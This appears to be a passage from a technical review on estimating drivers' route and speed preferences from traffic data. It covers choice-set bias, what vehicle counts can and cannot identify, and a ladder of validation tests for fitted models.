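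The choice set also depends on how the other cars behave in the analyst's simulation. In Huang and colleagues' main version, a surrounding car brakes if a candidate path cuts in front of it. In another version, all surrounding cars stick to their recorded paths, so some candidates that a real driver could have taken end in a simulated crash. With shared weights, the second version had a lower error than the main one on the clips used for fitting (2.16 metres against 2.23) but a higher error on test clips (3.17 against 2.68). Huang and colleagues suggest that losing those candidates biased the fit towards the training data.

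Tran and colleagues similarly point out that the analyst doesn't know which routes a driver considered, and that a generated list of routes can bias the weights unless the fit corrects for how the list was made. Recursive logit needs no list, but it assumes that drivers considered every route on the network. A sensible approach would be to fit the weights with several plausible sets of routes and treat the spread in the results as part of the uncertainty.

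Many road authorities have only counts of the vehicles that pass each point, not trajectories. Tran and colleagues note that the same counts can come from different sets of routes. Suppose 100 cars travel from one town to another. They take a north or a south road to a junction halfway, then a north or a south road onwards, and counters show 50 cars on each of the four roads. The counts would be the same whether every car stayed on its own side or every car crossed over at the junction. They also fit 80 cars staying and 20 crossing, which gives a weight on crossing of about −1.39, and 50 cars doing each, which gives a weight of zero.

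Counts are more useful for features of a single road, such as its length or speed limit. Multiplying each road's count by its length and adding the results gives the total distance driven, and maximum entropy needs only such totals. So if the analyst knows how many people travel between each pair of places, counts can be enough to estimate pooled weights on these features. Without those trip numbers, the analyst can't tell whether a road is busy because drivers like it or because it leads to where they work. To estimate a weight on crossing over, the analyst would need separate counts of each turn at the junction. No set of counts shows how drivers differ, because counts don't record which roads each driver took.

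### A ladder of tests

Since every step can distort the weights, a good fit is weak evidence that they are right. Tran and colleagues recommend that each study run the tests its strongest claim requires. Ordered roughly by how much they demand, the main ones are:

| Test | What passing shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories left out of the fit | The weights predict more driving by the same people on the same road | Whether quite different weights would do as well |
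| Drivers left out of the fit | The predictions extend to other people at that site | Whether they hold in other traffic |
| Closed-loop simulation | Errors stay small when the model lives with its own earlier decisions | Whether the traffic looks right for the right reasons |
| New sites | The weights don't just describe one road and its local habits | How drivers respond to a new rule or price |
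| Real interventions | The model forecasts the response to that kind of change | Other kinds of change, and whether drivers are better off |
| Recovery of known weights from simulated data | The method works if drivers behave as the model assumes | Whether real drivers behave that way |

A test can reject a set of weights only if those weights predict something different from what happened. Holding out more of the Stuttgart recordings for testing would not have shown that the desired speed of 250 km/h was wrong, because a driver who wanted to go at 60 would have behaved the same way in that traffic. A minute of driving on an empty road would have shown the error. An analyst can often find such a test in advance by looking for two sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and then for a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

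Closed-loop simulation is the first test in the table in which small errors can build up. Kurtc and Treiber's platoons are a mild version of it, since each simulated car follows another simulated car. Accumulated error is also why several fitted weights were changed in the side-by-side vehicle study.

New sites are a harder test if they differ in ways that help identify the weights. Another congested freeway, for example, would add little information about desired speed. A forecast of an intervention's effects, made without refitting the model, also has to include congestion feedback, because otherwise it could fail even if the weights are right. When no real change is available to test against, Tran and colleagues suggest changing the network in a simulation while keeping the drivers' preferences fixed and known. This tests the method's forecasts but doesn't show that real drivers' preferences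 would stay fixed.

The last test in the table needs no real drivers, so it makes sense to run it first. The analyst chooses some weights and simulates drivers who have them. The analyst then adds realistic position errors to the simulated paths, smooths them, cuts them into clips, deletes the destinations and generates candidates as in the real study. If the fit doesn't return the original weights, there is no reason to trust it on real data. The analyst can also add the distortions one at a time to see which affects the fitted weights most. Many studies simulate clean data instead, which tests the algorithm but doesn't show how flaws in the data affect the result.

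### Whether prediction is enough

A developer of traffic simulations might argue that any weights will do as long as the simulated cars behave like real ones. Tran and colleagues partly agree. They say behaviour cloning may be sufficient if the task is only to predict the next road a driver takes and conditions are stable. The first two tests in the table are probably enough for next month's traffic on the same road.

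But people often build simulations to study conditions nobody has recorded, such as a longer ramp, a lane full of automated cars or a sudden obstacle. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong parameters can lead an analyst to misjudge whether a small slowdown fades or grows as it passes down a line of cars. Some traffic jams start when such a slowdown grows.

Kesting and Treiber's cross-test shows that two models can fit one driver's data almost equally well but perform very differently on another's. When fitted to the second Stuttgart driver, the Intelligent Driver Model had an error of 26.2% and the Velocity Difference Model 26.7%. When Kesting and Treiber put both fitted models behind the car that the third driver had followed, the Intelligent Driver Model's error rose only to 27.0%, while the Velocity Difference Model produced a crash.
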